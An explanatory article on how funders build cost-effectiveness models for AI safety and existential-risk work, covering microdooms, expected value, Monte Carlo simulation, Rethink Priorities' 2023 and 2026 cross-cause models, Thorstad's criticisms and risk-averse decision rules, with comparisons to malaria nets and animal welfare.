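# Cost-effectiveness models that AI safety funders use to compare causes and scenarios

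## What a cost-effectiveness model for AI safety calculates

A cost-effectiveness model estimates how much good a sum of money does, so that a funder can compare ways of spending it. Global health charities have relied on such models for years. Some funders and research groups now also build them for AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe. The catastrophe is usually existential, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. Funders use the results to decide how much money AI safety should get compared with causes like malaria or farm animal welfare, and which possible AI futures to prepare for.

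Malaria is the usual point of comparison. In August 2026 Coefficient Giving (2026), a large philanthropic funder that also pays for AI safety work, announced its largest grant ever, $276 million for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It contributed $212 million, and the charity evaluator GiveWell contributed the rest. In its public record of the grant, *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), GiveWell expects the nets to avert 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 per death. That figure is also an estimate, since nobody will be able to identify the people saved, but people can check its parts. GiveWell normally starts from randomised trials. For this grant, according to GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date*, staff also compared their predictions for earlier net campaigns with a national survey, which showed close to the predicted fall in infections, and hired a local firm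 to interview households about the nets.

An AI safety grant can't be checked this way, because it changes the probability of an event that happens once or never. If the catastrophe doesn't come, the grant may have helped or may have been irrelevant, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of Terms* (Open Philanthropy was Coefficient Giving's earlier name) gives a different standard question for each kind of grant: how much it adds to health and wellbeing, or how much it lowers the chance of a disaster that endangers billions of people. To compare both kinds on one scale, somebody has to put a number on that change in probability and multiply it by what is at stake.

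### The formula

Most of the models are versions of one sum:

value per dollar = the sum, over all scenarios, of P(scenario) × stakes × marginal influence

A scenario is one way AI development could go, such as a fast or a slow arrival of very capable systems. P(scenario) is the probability the modeller assigns to it. The scenarios must not overlap, and their probabilities must add up to 1. The stakes are the value lost if catastrophe happens in that scenario, in whatever unit the model uses. Marginal influence is how much one more dollar or grant changes the probability of a good outcome in that scenario. These changes are tiny, so people often measure them in microdooms. One microdoom is a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe.

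The overall probability of catastrophe limits how much risk a grant can remove, but it is not a separate factor in the calculation. Some models use it as a step towards estimating marginal influence. The 2023 model from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, which compares health, animal welfare and existential risk projects, enters a project's effect as a proportional cut in yearly risk. Multiplying the proportional cut by the risk gives the absolute reduction. For example, if a scenario carries a 10% risk and a grant removes 0.004% of that risk, the absolute reduction is 4 in a million.

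With only one scenario, the sum reduces to risk reduction per dollar times the value of the future. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, does this multiplication in order to dispute its conclusion. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and many of these estimates first appeared on its forum.) Multiplying a risk reduction of 2.17 × 10⁻¹³ per dollar by a future worth 1.40 × 10⁵² lives gives 3.04 × 10³⁹ lives per dollar. A future valued that highly outweighs everything else in the calculation. Karnofsky (2018), in *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat (2018)*, described the same difficulty as a funder: preventing an existential catastrophe might equal preventing 7 billion premature deaths, or an astronomically larger number, depending on how one counts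 future generations.

Marginal influence is the effect of the next dollar, which is easy to confuse with the average effect of the dollars already spent. Suppose (these figures are invented) that AI safety spending so far totals $1 billion and has removed one percentage point of risk, which is 10,000 microdooms. The average cost is then $100,000 per microdoom. The next $1 million will probably remove fewer than ten microdooms, because funders tend to take the best opportunities first, so each further dollar does less good than the one before. Economists call this diminishing returns.

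A cost-effectiveness model also subtracts what would have happened without the grant. The malaria grant pays for 92 million nets, but GiveWell credits it with only about 46 million extra ones, mainly because the Global Fund, the other big funder of nets in the country, would otherwise have spent about $115 million on buying and delivering nets. Similarly, if another funder would have hired an AI safety researcher anyway, the grant's effect is whatever that funder does with the money it saved.

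### A worked example

Take a $1 million grant and two scenarios. In the fast one, with probability 0.2, the grant lowers the risk of catastrophe by 4 in a million. In the slow one, with probability 0.8, it lowers the risk by 0.5 in a million. The expected reduction is

0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 microdooms.

That is about $0.83 million per microdoom, or $833 billion per catastrophe averted. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive and nothing else counts, one microdoom is worth 8,000 lives in expectation. The grant then saves 9,600 lives in expectation, at $104 per life. The table shows the effect of doubling each input in turn.

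| Change | Microdooms | Cost per microdoom | Cost per catastrophe averted | Cost per present life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | $0.83M | $833B | $104 |
| Influence in the fast scenario doubles | 2.0 | $0.50M | $500B | $63 |
| Influence in the slow scenario doubles | 1.6 | $0.63M | $625B | $78 |
| Probability of the fast scenario doubles to 0.4 | 1.9 | $0.53M | $526B | $66 |
| Stakes double in both scenarios | 1.2 | $0.83M | $833B | $52 |
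| The same effect costs $2M | 1.2 | $1.67M | $1,667B | $208 |

(The slow scenario's 0.8 can't double. Raising it to 1 leaves 0.5 microdooms, at $2 million each.)

The fast scenario has a fifth of the probability but contributes two thirds of the result, so its inputs are the most useful ones to debate. Doubling the value assigned to the future doesn't change any of the risk columns, so people who disagree strongly about that value can still use microdooms to compare two safety grants.

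Multiplying the averages of the factors gives the wrong result when the factors are correlated. Suppose the stakes are twice as high in the fast scenario as in the slow one. Multiplying probability, stakes and influence within each scenario and adding the results gives 0.2 × 2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 = 2.0. Multiplying average stakes of 1.2 by average influence of 1.2 gives 1.44, which is more than a quarter too low. Rethink Priorities draws the inputs of its 2023 model independently and warns that correlations it left out could reverse the model's comparisons.

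### Expected value and simulation

The 1.2 microdooms are an expected value, which is the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. If a funder could make this grant in ten million copies of the world, the grant would avert a catastrophe in about twelve of them and make no difference to whether catastrophe struck in the rest. Funders don't have to rank grants by this average. Some models use a different risk profile, meaning a different rule for reducing a spread of possible results to one score.

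The inputs are guesses, so many modellers replace each number with a range. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for each input from its range, computes the result, and repeats this many thousands of times. The average of the results estimates the expected value, and their spread shows how uncertain the modeller should be. Rethink Priorities uses 150,000 draws and also simulates failure. If a project has a 30% chance of failing, the program makes it fail in about 30% of the runs, chosen at random, rather than reducing every result by 30%. A failed run has zero value, or negative value if the work backfires and raises the risk.

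Rare successes are a problem for this method. A batch of 150,000 simulated runs of the two-scenario grant would contain an average of 0.18 averted catastrophes, so about five batches in six would show no averted catastrophes. The problem was worse for Rethink Priorities when it allowed for a long future. The average switched between positive and negative from one batch to the next and stabilized only after billions of draws.

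### Units and how to convert them

Health models mostly count disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each of which is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Plain life-years count time alive regardless of its quality. Both units already include how much is at stake. Rethink Priorities reports all its results, including those for existential risk, in the equivalent of DALYs averted per $1,000.

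Risk units measure how much the probability of a catastrophe falls, without counting how much is at stake, and they differ from one another only by powers of ten. A reduction of 0.01 percentage points, called a basis point in finance, is 100 microdooms. A whole catastrophe averted, or "world saved", is 10,000 basis points, or a million microdooms.

The basis-point version became popular in large part through *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off* (2021), a question that a forum user named Linch asked other effective altruists. Linch tentatively answered that funders should be comfortable paying around $100 million for a 0.01% reduction in existential risk, if the estimate behind it was solid, and should refuse to pay far more than $10 billion. One reply cited an estimate by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, roughly $200 trillion per world saved, which she intended as a conservative figure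 for research into faster responses to new pathogens. *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism*, a later post from SoGive, which recommends charities to donors, gathered such answers and tentatively proposed their median, £750 million, as a standard.

| Estimate | Per microdoom | Per 0.01 percentage point | Per world saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-scenario grant | $0.83M | $83M | $833B |
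| Linch's comfortable price | $1M | $100M | $1T |
| Median bar in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective* | $4.6M | $461M | $4.6T |
| SoGive's tentative standard | £7.5M | £750M | £7.5T |
| Cotra's conservative figure | $200M | $20B | $200T |

"Dollars per world saved" is the cost of reducing risk at the current margin, scaled up to the whole risk. Spending $833 billion would not eliminate the risk, because returns would diminish long before all the money was spent.

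With 8 billion people alive, removing 0.01 percentage points of extinction risk saves 800,000 lives in expectation. At the malaria grant's cost of about $4,100 per death averted, saving that many would cost about $3.3 billion. A safety grant that removes risk for less than $3.3 billion per 0.01 percentage point therefore beats the malaria grant, even counting only present lives. At Cotra's $20 billion, the safety grant loses, because it spends $25,000 per life. This comparison depends heavily on whether the grant actually reduces risk by the amount assumed. Apart from the invented grant, the rows in the table are mostly prices that people say they would accept, and none measures what a grant achieved.

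Counting lives also treats a child saved from malaria and an adult saved from extinction as equal, which counting life-years would not. The benefit of malaria nets depends in turn on how long humanity survives. As a commenter on the SoGive post pointed out, if humanity has only five years left, a child saved from malaria gains five years instead of about forty, and nets would have to become eight times cheaper to remain as cost-effective.

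The period is also easy to mistake, because "0.01% of existential risk" can mean risk this century or risk over the whole future. SoGive worked through a case in which humanity could last at most another 800,000 years and the risk per century stays constant. Cutting the cumulative risk by 0.01 percentage points would then require cutting the risk per century from one in six to about 11 in 10,000, a drop of 16.56 percentage points. The two meanings are close only under an extreme form of the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now and will fall to a low level if humanity survives this period.

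### Three kinds of tool

Rethink Priorities' 2023 model is an explicit model for comparing projects from different causes on one scale. It therefore requires a value for every factor in the formula and a weight for a hen's suffering relative to a human's.

A funder that has already set money aside for AI safety can skip most of this. If every candidate grant protects the same future, the stakes cancel out and the grants differ only in their influence, weighted by scenario. The stakes don't cancel out if some scenarios have much more at stake than others. The funder can then rank the grants or set a bar, which is the lowest expected cost-effectiveness it will fund. Open Philanthropy has sorted its catastrophic-risk grants into five tiers, with tier 5 the lowest it would fund. GiveWell's bar at the time of the malaria grant was 6 times its benchmark, and the grant scored about 16 times the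 benchmark.

A funder's bar depends on its budget and the alternatives, so it can be lower than what the benefit is worth. Someone who counts only present lives could justify paying $3 billion to reduce risk by 0.01 percentage points, but should turn that price down while good grants that achieve the same reduction for $100 million go unfunded. In AI safety, people have often set the bar by working backwards. Linch started from a project that people had recently become willing to fund. In the same thread, William Kiely started from another person's guess that grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which works on existential risk, do 10 to 100 times as much good per dollar as global health grants. He derived a bar of $34 million to $340 million per basis point, though he called the method wrong. SoGive found that most projects publish no estimate to compare with a bar, and suggested applying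 the bar to whole categories of work.

Other models cover a single link between money and safety. A training programme might produce one additional researcher per $100,000, or ten per $1 million. If each of them lowers the risk by 0.12 microdooms, $1 million again buys a reduction of 1.2 microdooms. The cost per researcher can be estimated reasonably well from budgets and alumni records. There are no comparable records for estimating how much each researcher lowers the risk, and if that figure is wrong by a factor of ten, the result will be too.

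## Rethink Priorities' 2023 cross-cause model

Rethink Priorities built its first cross-cause model to test two beliefs that had moved a lot of money within effective altruism. One is that funders should always choose the option with the highest expected value, and the other is that doing so means putting existential risk ahead of every other cause. Its Worldview Investigations Team examined both in autumn 2023 in a series of reports, the CURVE sequence (Causes and Uncertainty: Rethinking Value in Expectation). The opening post, *Causes and uncertainty*, explains the team's doubts. A funder who maximises expected value will accept any chance of success, however tiny, if the reward is large enough. In the extreme, such a funder would hand their wallet to a stranger who claims magical powers and promises a fortune tomorrow. The case for putting existential risk first also depends on guesses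 about the far future that differ by many orders of magnitude.

Rethink Priorities released the model as a free web tool near the end of the sequence. Eight people designed and programmed it, and one of them, Derek Shiller, wrote the overview. Users could replace the inputs with their own, and Rethink Priorities also meant to use the model to choose among its own research projects. A newer model has since succeeded it, and in May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a fund that uses the newer model to divide donors' money between causes (Rethink Priorities, 2026). The 2023 results are therefore out of date, but the arguments about them still apply to later models.

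### An AI project, step by step

The tool came with two ready-made AI safety projects, one small and one enormous. The enormous one, the "AI misalignment megaproject", had these default inputs:

- It costs between $8 billion and $28 billion.
- It has a 97.3% chance of not changing the level of risk at all.
- If it does change the risk, it has a 70% chance of lowering it and a 30% chance of raising it.
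- If it raises the risk, the increase is 30% as large as the reduction would have been.

On average, then, the project achieves

0.027 × (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.027 × 0.61 = 0.0165,

or about 1.6% of what a success would achieve. The next input is how much a success achieves. A user quoted a range of 0.001 to 0.05 from the tool without naming the project. The range fits the megaproject far better than the small project, whose range was 0.000001 to 0.000055. The tool's wording (it "reduces absolute existential risk by a factor") doesn't make clear whether 0.02 means two percentage points of risk or 2% of whatever risk there is.

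If it means two percentage points, the expected reduction is 0.0165 × 0.02, or about 329 microdooms. At a cost of $18 billion, the middle of the range, that is $55 million per microdoom.

The last input is the value of the future protected. By default, the tool stopped counting in 3023 and limited the population to what the Earth can support. If 10 billion people are alive throughout that millennium (a round number chosen for this example), survival protects 10 trillion life-years. The project then saves 3.3 billion life-years in expectation, or 183 per $1,000, which is close to the tool's own result of 154 DALYs per $1,000.

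If 0.02 instead means 2% of an existing risk of 10%, the result falls by a factor of ten, to 18 per $1,000. The project then drops from far above the tool's benchmark for good health charities to slightly below it. If the estimate includes only the 8 billion people alive today, the project would cost about $6,800 per life even on the more generous reading of 0.02, compared with about $4,100 per death averted for GiveWell's malaria grant.

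One run of the tool soon after its release, with the default settings, gave these averages:

| Project | DALYs averted per $1,000 |
|---|---|
| Chicken welfare | 719 |
| AI misalignment megaproject | 154 |
| Portfolio of biosecurity projects | 132 |
| Nanotechnology safety megaproject | 73 |
| Good global health project | 39 |
| Carp welfare | 36 |
| Health project at GiveWell's bar | 21 |
| Shrimp welfare | 7.8 |
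| Cash transfers | 1.7 |

Rethink Priorities staff asked people not to take the model's defaults seriously. In replies under the announcement, they said they had hoped to supply fairly authoritative numbers but couldn't agree on them, so they settled for a starting point that users should change. One commenter objected that many users would keep the defaults anyway.

Another critic thought that $8 billion or more ought to buy better than a 3% chance of success. The staff replied that money alone may not do much. The project makes no difference if the technical problems are too hard to solve on any budget, or easy enough to be solved without it. Between those extremes, somebody still has to persuade AI developers to adopt the solution. The 2.7% is a guess at how narrow the range is in which the project would change the outcome. The staff did concede that the model's defaults oddly made the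 megaproject more likely to fail than the small project.

The health and AI rows are also less comparable than they look. The tool counted up to a thousand years of benefits for an AI project, but it took the cost-effectiveness of health projects as given and did not model the effects of saving a child or making a village richer over the same period. It distinguished extinction from smaller catastrophes but left out futures about as bad as extinction, such as a permanent dictatorship run with the help of AI.

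### Why later risk decides the result

In the model, a project changes the risk for only a few decades, so its value depends on how long humanity would last afterwards.

Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth v, and the risk of extinction is r in every century. If humanity gets through this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is

v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v/r.

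A project that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of getting through it by f·r. The gain is

f·r × v/r = f·v.

The risk r cancels out, so a project that removes a hundredth of this century's risk gains a hundredth of a century's value whether r is 20% or 2%. A higher risk gives the project more to remove, but it also shortens the future that the project protects. Even a project that removed all of this century's risk would gain only one century's worth of value.

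Now let the risk fall to a lower level s after this century, as in the time of perils hypothesis. The future after a successful escape is worth v/s, so the gain becomes f·v × r/s. With a risk of 20% this century and 0.1% per century afterwards, that is

f × 0.2 × v/0.001 = 200·f·v.

The project is the same and does the same thing to the same risk, yet it is worth 200 times as much.

| Risk in each later century | Value of the future if humanity survives this century | Gain from cutting this century's 20% risk by a fraction f |
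|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5v | f·v |
| 1% | 100v | 20·f·v |
| 0.1% | 1,000v | 200·f·v |
| 0.01% | 10,000v | 2,000·f·v |

The gain is also smaller if the dangerous period lasts longer. If the 20% risk lasts for ten centuries before it falls to 0.1%, the gain drops from 200·f·v to about 28·f·v, because humanity will probably die out in one of the other nine centuries. If the 20% risk lasts for twenty centuries, the gain is about 4·f·v.

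The calculations so far assume that every century has the same value. Arvo Muñoz Morán relaxed that assumption in Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*, which extends a model by the philosopher Toby Ord. He combined several paths for risk with five paths for growth in value. One of these is cubic growth, which results if humanity spreads through space at a constant speed in all directions, since the volume it occupies then grows with the cube of time. In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk about the CURVE results, Clatterbuck (2024) gave the most extreme comparison, in which a future with a time of perils and cubic growth was worth 110 million times as much as one with constant risk and no growth.

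Muñoz Morán also found that persistence, or how long a project keeps the risk down, strongly affected the results. A safety law repealed after five years is worth much less than one that lowers the risk for a century.

### Thorstad's criticisms and the replies

The constant-risk result is central to a criticism by the philosopher David Thorstad. Many people who think that extinction is quite likely also think that preventing it has astronomical value. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that the first belief undermines the second across a range of assumptions. A forum *Summary* of the paper gives the same upper limit on that value as the algebra does, namely the value of the current century. To justify a higher value, someone who thinks risk is high this century has to expect much lower risk in later centuries, and needs some reason to expect the change. In the CURVE sequence itself,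 David Rhys Bernard also gave reasons to doubt the time of perils.

In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a series on the blog Reflective altruism, Thorstad criticizes a well-known calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom multiplied a future of 10¹⁶ lives by a reduction in existential risk of one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸. The result is 100 million lives, even though the reduction appears minuscule.

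Thorstad objects that, as in SoGive's calculation, a tiny cut in cumulative risk requires a very large cut in the risk per century. The figure of 10¹⁶ lives assumes a billion people living on Earth for a billion years, or ten million centuries. The risk per century has to average less than about 2 in a million for humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long. Anyone who puts this century's risk at 10% or 20% and still multiplies by 10¹⁶ lives is therefore assuming that risk will fall enormously and stay low for ten million centuries.

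He also criticises the population figures. Large estimates of the future usually assume that humanity will fill whatever space can support it, but actual populations depend on how many children people have. In the formula above, a shrinking population has much the same effect as extinction risk. If the population falls by 1% per century, the gain in the time of perils case drops from 200·f·v to about 18·f·v. If it falls by 20% per century, the gain is back to roughly f·v, even though later extinction risk is only 0.1%. If the population instead grows by 1% per century, the sum grows without limit, and the answer depends on where the modeller stops counting. One of the tool's builders guessed that the expected value of reaching the far future is infinite, if it isn't undefined.

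Defenders of existential risk work mostly accept the algebra and reply that nobody knows which risk path is true, so a funder should average over them. A funder with a credence of 10% in the time of perils (with later risk at 0.1%) and 90% in constant risk gets

0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 1 = 20.9,

in units of f·v. The unlikely hypothesis supplies 96% of the total. A commenter on the model made this argument in a stronger form: most of the value lies in worlds where the long-run risk is extremely low, even for people who think such worlds improbable. The same commenter complained that the defaults undervalued work on the long-term future by a factor of more than 10²⁰, since getting through the dangerous period might be worth the equivalent of 10⁷⁰ happy lives. Another objected to Thorstad directly, saying that his calculations implicitly give a vanishingly small probability to a civilisation spread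 across many stars, which no single disaster could destroy.

Averaging is right for someone who maximises expected value, but it makes the problem of unsupported inputs worse. If the credence in the time of perils falls from 10% to 1%, and the later risk falls from 0.1% to 0.001% per century, the average rises from 20.9 to about 201. The less plausible scenario produces a higher average because its future is so much longer, and no evidence limits how low the later risk can go.

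A sceptic in the same discussion pointed out that, with today's population and lifespans, a future of 10⁷⁰ lives requires a risk per century of about 10⁻⁶⁰. The sceptic said people tend to give roughly similar probabilities to futures of 10⁵⁰ and 10⁷⁰ lives because both numbers are beyond intuition. Under a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1, a common choice, the probability density at the larger figure is 10⁻⁴⁰ times the density at the smaller one. The choice of distribution would then decide the result, and the sceptic admitted that this choice is fairly arbitrary too.

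### How a few simulations carry the average

The tool's output shows a milder version of the same problem, even with its thousand-year limit. In the run that gave the AI megaproject an average of 154 DALYs per $1,000, more than 99.6% of the simulations showed no effect. Leaving out the most extreme 0.1% of the 150,000 simulations, 75 at each end, reduced the average to 27, so about 150 simulations accounted for more than four fifths of the megaproject's estimated value. Leaving out the most extreme 1% reduced the average to zero.

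A simulation produces a large number only if several unlikely things happen together: the project changes the risk, that change determines whether a catastrophe happens, and the future that follows is long and populous. When users removed the thousand-year limit, the last condition mattered most. With cubic growth, spreading through space ten times as fast fills a thousand times the volume, so one simulation with fast expansion can outweigh hundreds of others.

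When the tool allowed for a long future, the average kept changing sign because it depends largely on the largest value in a batch, which may come from a simulation in which the project backfired. If a project backfires in a quarter of the cases where it matters, about a quarter of the batches will have a negative average, even though the true expected value is positive.

Better computation solves part of this problem. A commenter suggested calculating the chance of averting extinction directly and simulating only the value of averting it, which would avoid 150,000 draws, almost all of them zero. Michael Dickens, who had helped build the tool, wrote code for more exact methods in his spare time after the release, but said adapting the tool to them would take a long time.

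Rethink Priorities found that the value of existential risk work in its model depended mostly on when humanity's successors die out and how fast they spread, and hardly at all on the value of an individual life. It was more surprised that rare combinations of extreme inputs also supplied much of the expected value of ordinary projects. The endpoints of an uncertain input's range can therefore determine the answer, yet modellers rarely have a good reason for their exact choice, and more computation can't provide one. Rethink Priorities also gave an example of a correlation missing from the model that would reverse the result. If projects were more likely to backfire in the worlds where humanity spreads fastest, the expected value of existential risk work could be hugely negative.

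Rethink Priorities concluded that the tool was unfit for definitive comparisons between causes and was mainly useful for showing people what their own assumptions imply. Later attempts to limit extreme results include shrinking very high estimates towards a prior expectation, and the "upside-skeptical" scoring in the 2026 model, which gives less weight to the best outcomes.

### What each kind of risk aversion penalises

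Ranking projects by something other than the average is another way to limit the influence of rare successes. Laura Duffy, one of the model's builders, studied how the ranking of causes changes under different risk profiles. The CURVE team distinguished three attitudes to risk that people often call by the same name. Some people most want to avoid the worst states of the world, others want to avoid wasting their money or doing harm with it, and others dislike acting on probabilities that are little more than guesses.

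For people who want to avoid the worst, economists and philosophers have a standard formula, which Lara Buchak named risk-weighted expected utility. Put the possible outcomes in order from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting at least xᵢ. Then

REU = x₁ + g(P₂)(x₂ − x₁) + g(P₃)(x₃ − x₂) + … + g(Pₙ)(xₙ − xₙ₋₁).

If g(P) = P, this is ordinary expected value. A risk-averse person uses a function that makes each P smaller, such as g(P) = Pᵃ with a greater than 1. Every improvement over the worst case then gets a weight lower than its probability, and the reduction is proportionally largest for unlikely improvements.

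Duffy set the strength of the aversion using a choice between saving 10 lives for certain and taking a bet that might save 1,000. A risk-neutral person takes the bet if its chance of success is above 1%. Duffy treated people who want more than 5% as moderately risk-averse, based on her own intuition and a Twitter poll. With the power function above, a 5% threshold gives a = 1.54. Her low setting is labeled 0.03, which appears to mean a 3% threshold, or a = 1.31.

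The effect of the formula depends on what x measures. If x is the state of the whole world, with extinction worth 0 and survival worth 1, a project that raises the chance of survival from 90% to 90.1% has an expected value of 0.001. With a = 1.31, the risk-weighted gain is about 0.00127, so this kind of risk aversion raises the project's value by about 27%.

Now let x be the difference that the project makes. Suppose it has 2 chances in 1,000 of averting a catastrophe (+1), 1 chance in 1,000 of causing one (−1), and otherwise changes nothing (0). Its expected value is again +0.001. The risk-weighted value is

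−1 + 0.999^1.31 + 0.002^1.31 ≈ −0.0013 + 0.0003 = −0.001.

The function treats the chance of doing good as a seventh of what it is and the chance of doing harm as slightly larger than it is, so a worthwhile project ends up with a negative value. Duffy calls this version difference-making risk-weighted expected utility, or DMREU. It barely changes the value of a malaria charity, which is nearly certain to help somebody.

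She also used weighted linear utility (WLU), in a form developed by Christopher Bottomley and Timothy Williamson:

WLU = Σ p·w(x)·x / Σ p·w(x).

Here w(x) is a weight that falls as x rises, so good results count for less and bad ones for more. If a gain of 100 has a weight of 0.5, no change has a weight of 1, and a loss of 100 has a weight of 1.5, then with the probabilities in the last example, an expected gain of 0.1 becomes a loss of about 0.05.

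A funder who is averse to ambiguity gives extra weight to the lower estimates of a grant's effect. Suppose three equally credible experts expect a grant to reduce risk by −1, 2 and 5 microdooms, where a minus sign means more risk. The plain average is a reduction of 2 microdooms, but weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 bring it down to 1.1. Duffy's version of this approach, expected difference made (EDM), penalizes existential risk work less than DMREU does. It gives a project credit for lowering the probability of a catastrophe, whether or not a catastrophe would have happened.

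### How existential risk work ranked against animals and malaria nets

In a companion report for Rethink Priorities, Duffy applied these rules to what she called the common-sense case for existential risk work, the argument that such work beats other causes even if nobody cares about the far future. She counted only people living in the next 120 to 180 years, roughly until her generation's grandchildren or great-great-grandchildren have died, and assumed that population and quality of life stay near today's levels. She then imagined twelve ways of spending $100 million on existential risk, none of them specific to AI. Her inputs resembled those for the AI megaproject, except that she assumed a 20% or 90% chance of having any effect, instead of 2.7%.

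Her risk-neutral results are easy to approximate. A population of eight billion over 150 years lives 1.2 trillion life-years, so a project that removes one basis point of risk per $1 billion saves 120 life-years per $1,000. Her project 7 removes 7.2 basis points per $1 billion in expectation, which gives 864 life-years per $1,000, compared with 844 in her simulation.

The same conversion gives the risk reduction that existential risk work needs to match other causes. Malaria nets scored 19.1 in Clatterbuck's model, which a project matches by reducing existential risk by about 0.16 basis points per $1 billion. Campaigns to free hens from cages scored 1,132, and matching them takes about 9.4 basis points per $1 billion, or $106 million per basis point. That is close to Linch's comfortable price of $100 million. It is also near the top of the range of 0.1 to 10 basis points per $1 billion that,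 according to Clatterbuck, existential risk researchers gave for effective projects.

The table shows some of the results. Its risk-averse columns use Duffy's logarithmic scores, in which 2 means 100 units per $1,000, 3 means 1,000 units, and −2 means a loss of 100 units.

| Project | Risk-neutral, DALYs per $1,000 | DMREU, low aversion | WLU, low aversion | EDM, higher aversion | Avoiding the worst (REU), moderate aversion |
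|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing ammonia in shrimp farms | 1,471 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Cage-free campaigns | 1,132 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Project 7: likely to help, large effect | 844 | −1.2 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Project 9: long shot, very large effect | 806 | −2.7 | −2.7 | −2.6 | 2.1 |
| Project 4: likely to help, modest effect | 188 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Cage-free campaigns, low weight on hens | 73 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
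| Stunning shrimp before slaughter | 38 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Malaria nets | 19.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Project 1: long shot, modest effect | 13 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −1.1 | 0.4 |

Projects 7 and 9 have almost the same expected value, but Project 9 has only a 20% chance of having any effect and, if it does, a 45% chance of making things worse. It is one of the best projects by expected value but the worst in the table in three of the four risk-averse columns. Cage-free campaigns stay near the top in every column. Their score depends on how much a hen's suffering counts, and Duffy's default was generous. It assumed that if hens are sentient, their capacity for welfare averages 0.29 of a human's. Lowering that to between 0.01 and 0.04 reduces the campaigns' score from 1,132 to 73, which is still higher than the score for malaria nets.

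Duffy considered two projects competitive if their cost-effectiveness was within a factor of ten, because she thought the estimates were too rough for finer distinctions. By that standard, the common-sense case is weak. Her more cautious existential risk projects were only competitive with malaria nets, and her most optimistic plausible ones were about 40 times as cost-effective as nets.

There are two reasons to be cautious about Duffy's numbers. Projects 4 and 7 have the same chances of helping and harming, but project 7 has a larger effect, so its DMREU score should be higher. Instead, project 4 scores about 2 and project 7 about −16, most likely because the simulation contained too few catastrophes to give a stable answer. Also, in Duffy's table, the existential risk projects lose most of their value under the rule for avoiding the worst outcomes, with project 7 falling from 844 to roughly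 130, while malaria nets keep theirs. This contradicts her statement that wanting to avoid the worst raises the value of existential risk work relative to other causes.

She revised the report on 7 November 2023. She reran the model with a corrected figure for the burden of malaria. The correction affected only the REU columns and made no appreciable difference. She also changed the summary table to the logarithmic scores used here.

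There is less evidence from 2023 on AI in particular. In the web tool, the AI misalignment megaproject scored between −56 and 154 DALYs per $1,000 depending on the risk profile, and most of the risk-averse scores were negative. This result follows from the assumption that a project has a 30% chance of backfiring if it has any effect. Clatterbuck stressed that she was speculating when she suggested that AI governance and evaluations of AI models would do well under every kind of risk aversion. A pause in AI development looked riskier to her because less scrupulous developers might use it to get ahead, and work on new agentic capabilities looked riskiest.

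## How the 2026 Cross-Cause Fund model scores an AI safety fund

Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund on 20 May 2026. The fund pools donations and uses the results of Rethink Priorities' newer cross-cause model to divide them among eight specialist funds. A free tool, Donor Compass, lets users run the same model on their own assumptions. The sums are small so far, and Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund* puts the first round of payments at just over $700,000.

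Two of the eight funds, GiveWell's All Grants Fund and the Lead Exposure Action Fund (LEAF), work on global health. LEAF tries to reduce lead poisoning. Three funds work on animal welfare, and the remaining three try to prevent global catastrophes. Sentinel Bio funds biosecurity work, and Longview Philanthropy runs a Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund and the Frontier AI Fund, which is the only AI safety fund in the model. Longview has given grants to Rethink Priorities, which discloses this and says its estimates are independent.

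Scoring a fund is harder than scoring a single project because the modeller has to guess what the fund will support next. Rethink Priorities asked the funds for data where it could and otherwise made estimates from existing research and expert opinion.

### The grid and the score

For each effect of a fund, such as life-years saved, the launch version of the model reduces thousands of simulated results to 48 numbers, one for each combination of eight risk profiles and six time periods. The periods break at 5, 10, 20, 100 and 500 years from now. Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* defines the profiles. The neutral profile is ordinary expected value. "Upside skeptical" gives less weight to the best results, "downside critical" multiplies every harm by five, and "combined" does both. The other four are versions of weighted linear utility, the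 rule from Duffy's 2023 report that gives less weight to large gains and more to large losses.

A worldview then supplies a moral weight for each effect, a time factor between 0 and 1 for each period, and a choice of risk profile. The score for one effect is

score = moral weight × the sum, over the six periods, of value × time factor,

and a fund's total is the sum over its effects.

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* goes through this for a worldview that cares only about humans and is neutral about risk. A life-year has a weight of 1, a year of disability averted 0.8, and a doubling of one person's income for a year 0.3. The time factors fall from 1 in the first five years through 0.95, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.50 to 0.10 for everything after 500 years. GiveWell's fund saves 11,706 life-years in the first period, then 910, 325 and 65, and none after a century. Its score for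 life-years is therefore

11,706 × 1 + 910 × 0.95 + 325 × 0.85 + 65 × 0.70 = 12,892.

Rethink Priorities reports 12,895 life-years, a negligible difference. The grid measures impact per $1 million, so each life-year costs about $77. Adding the effects on disability and income brings GiveWell's total to about 20,024.

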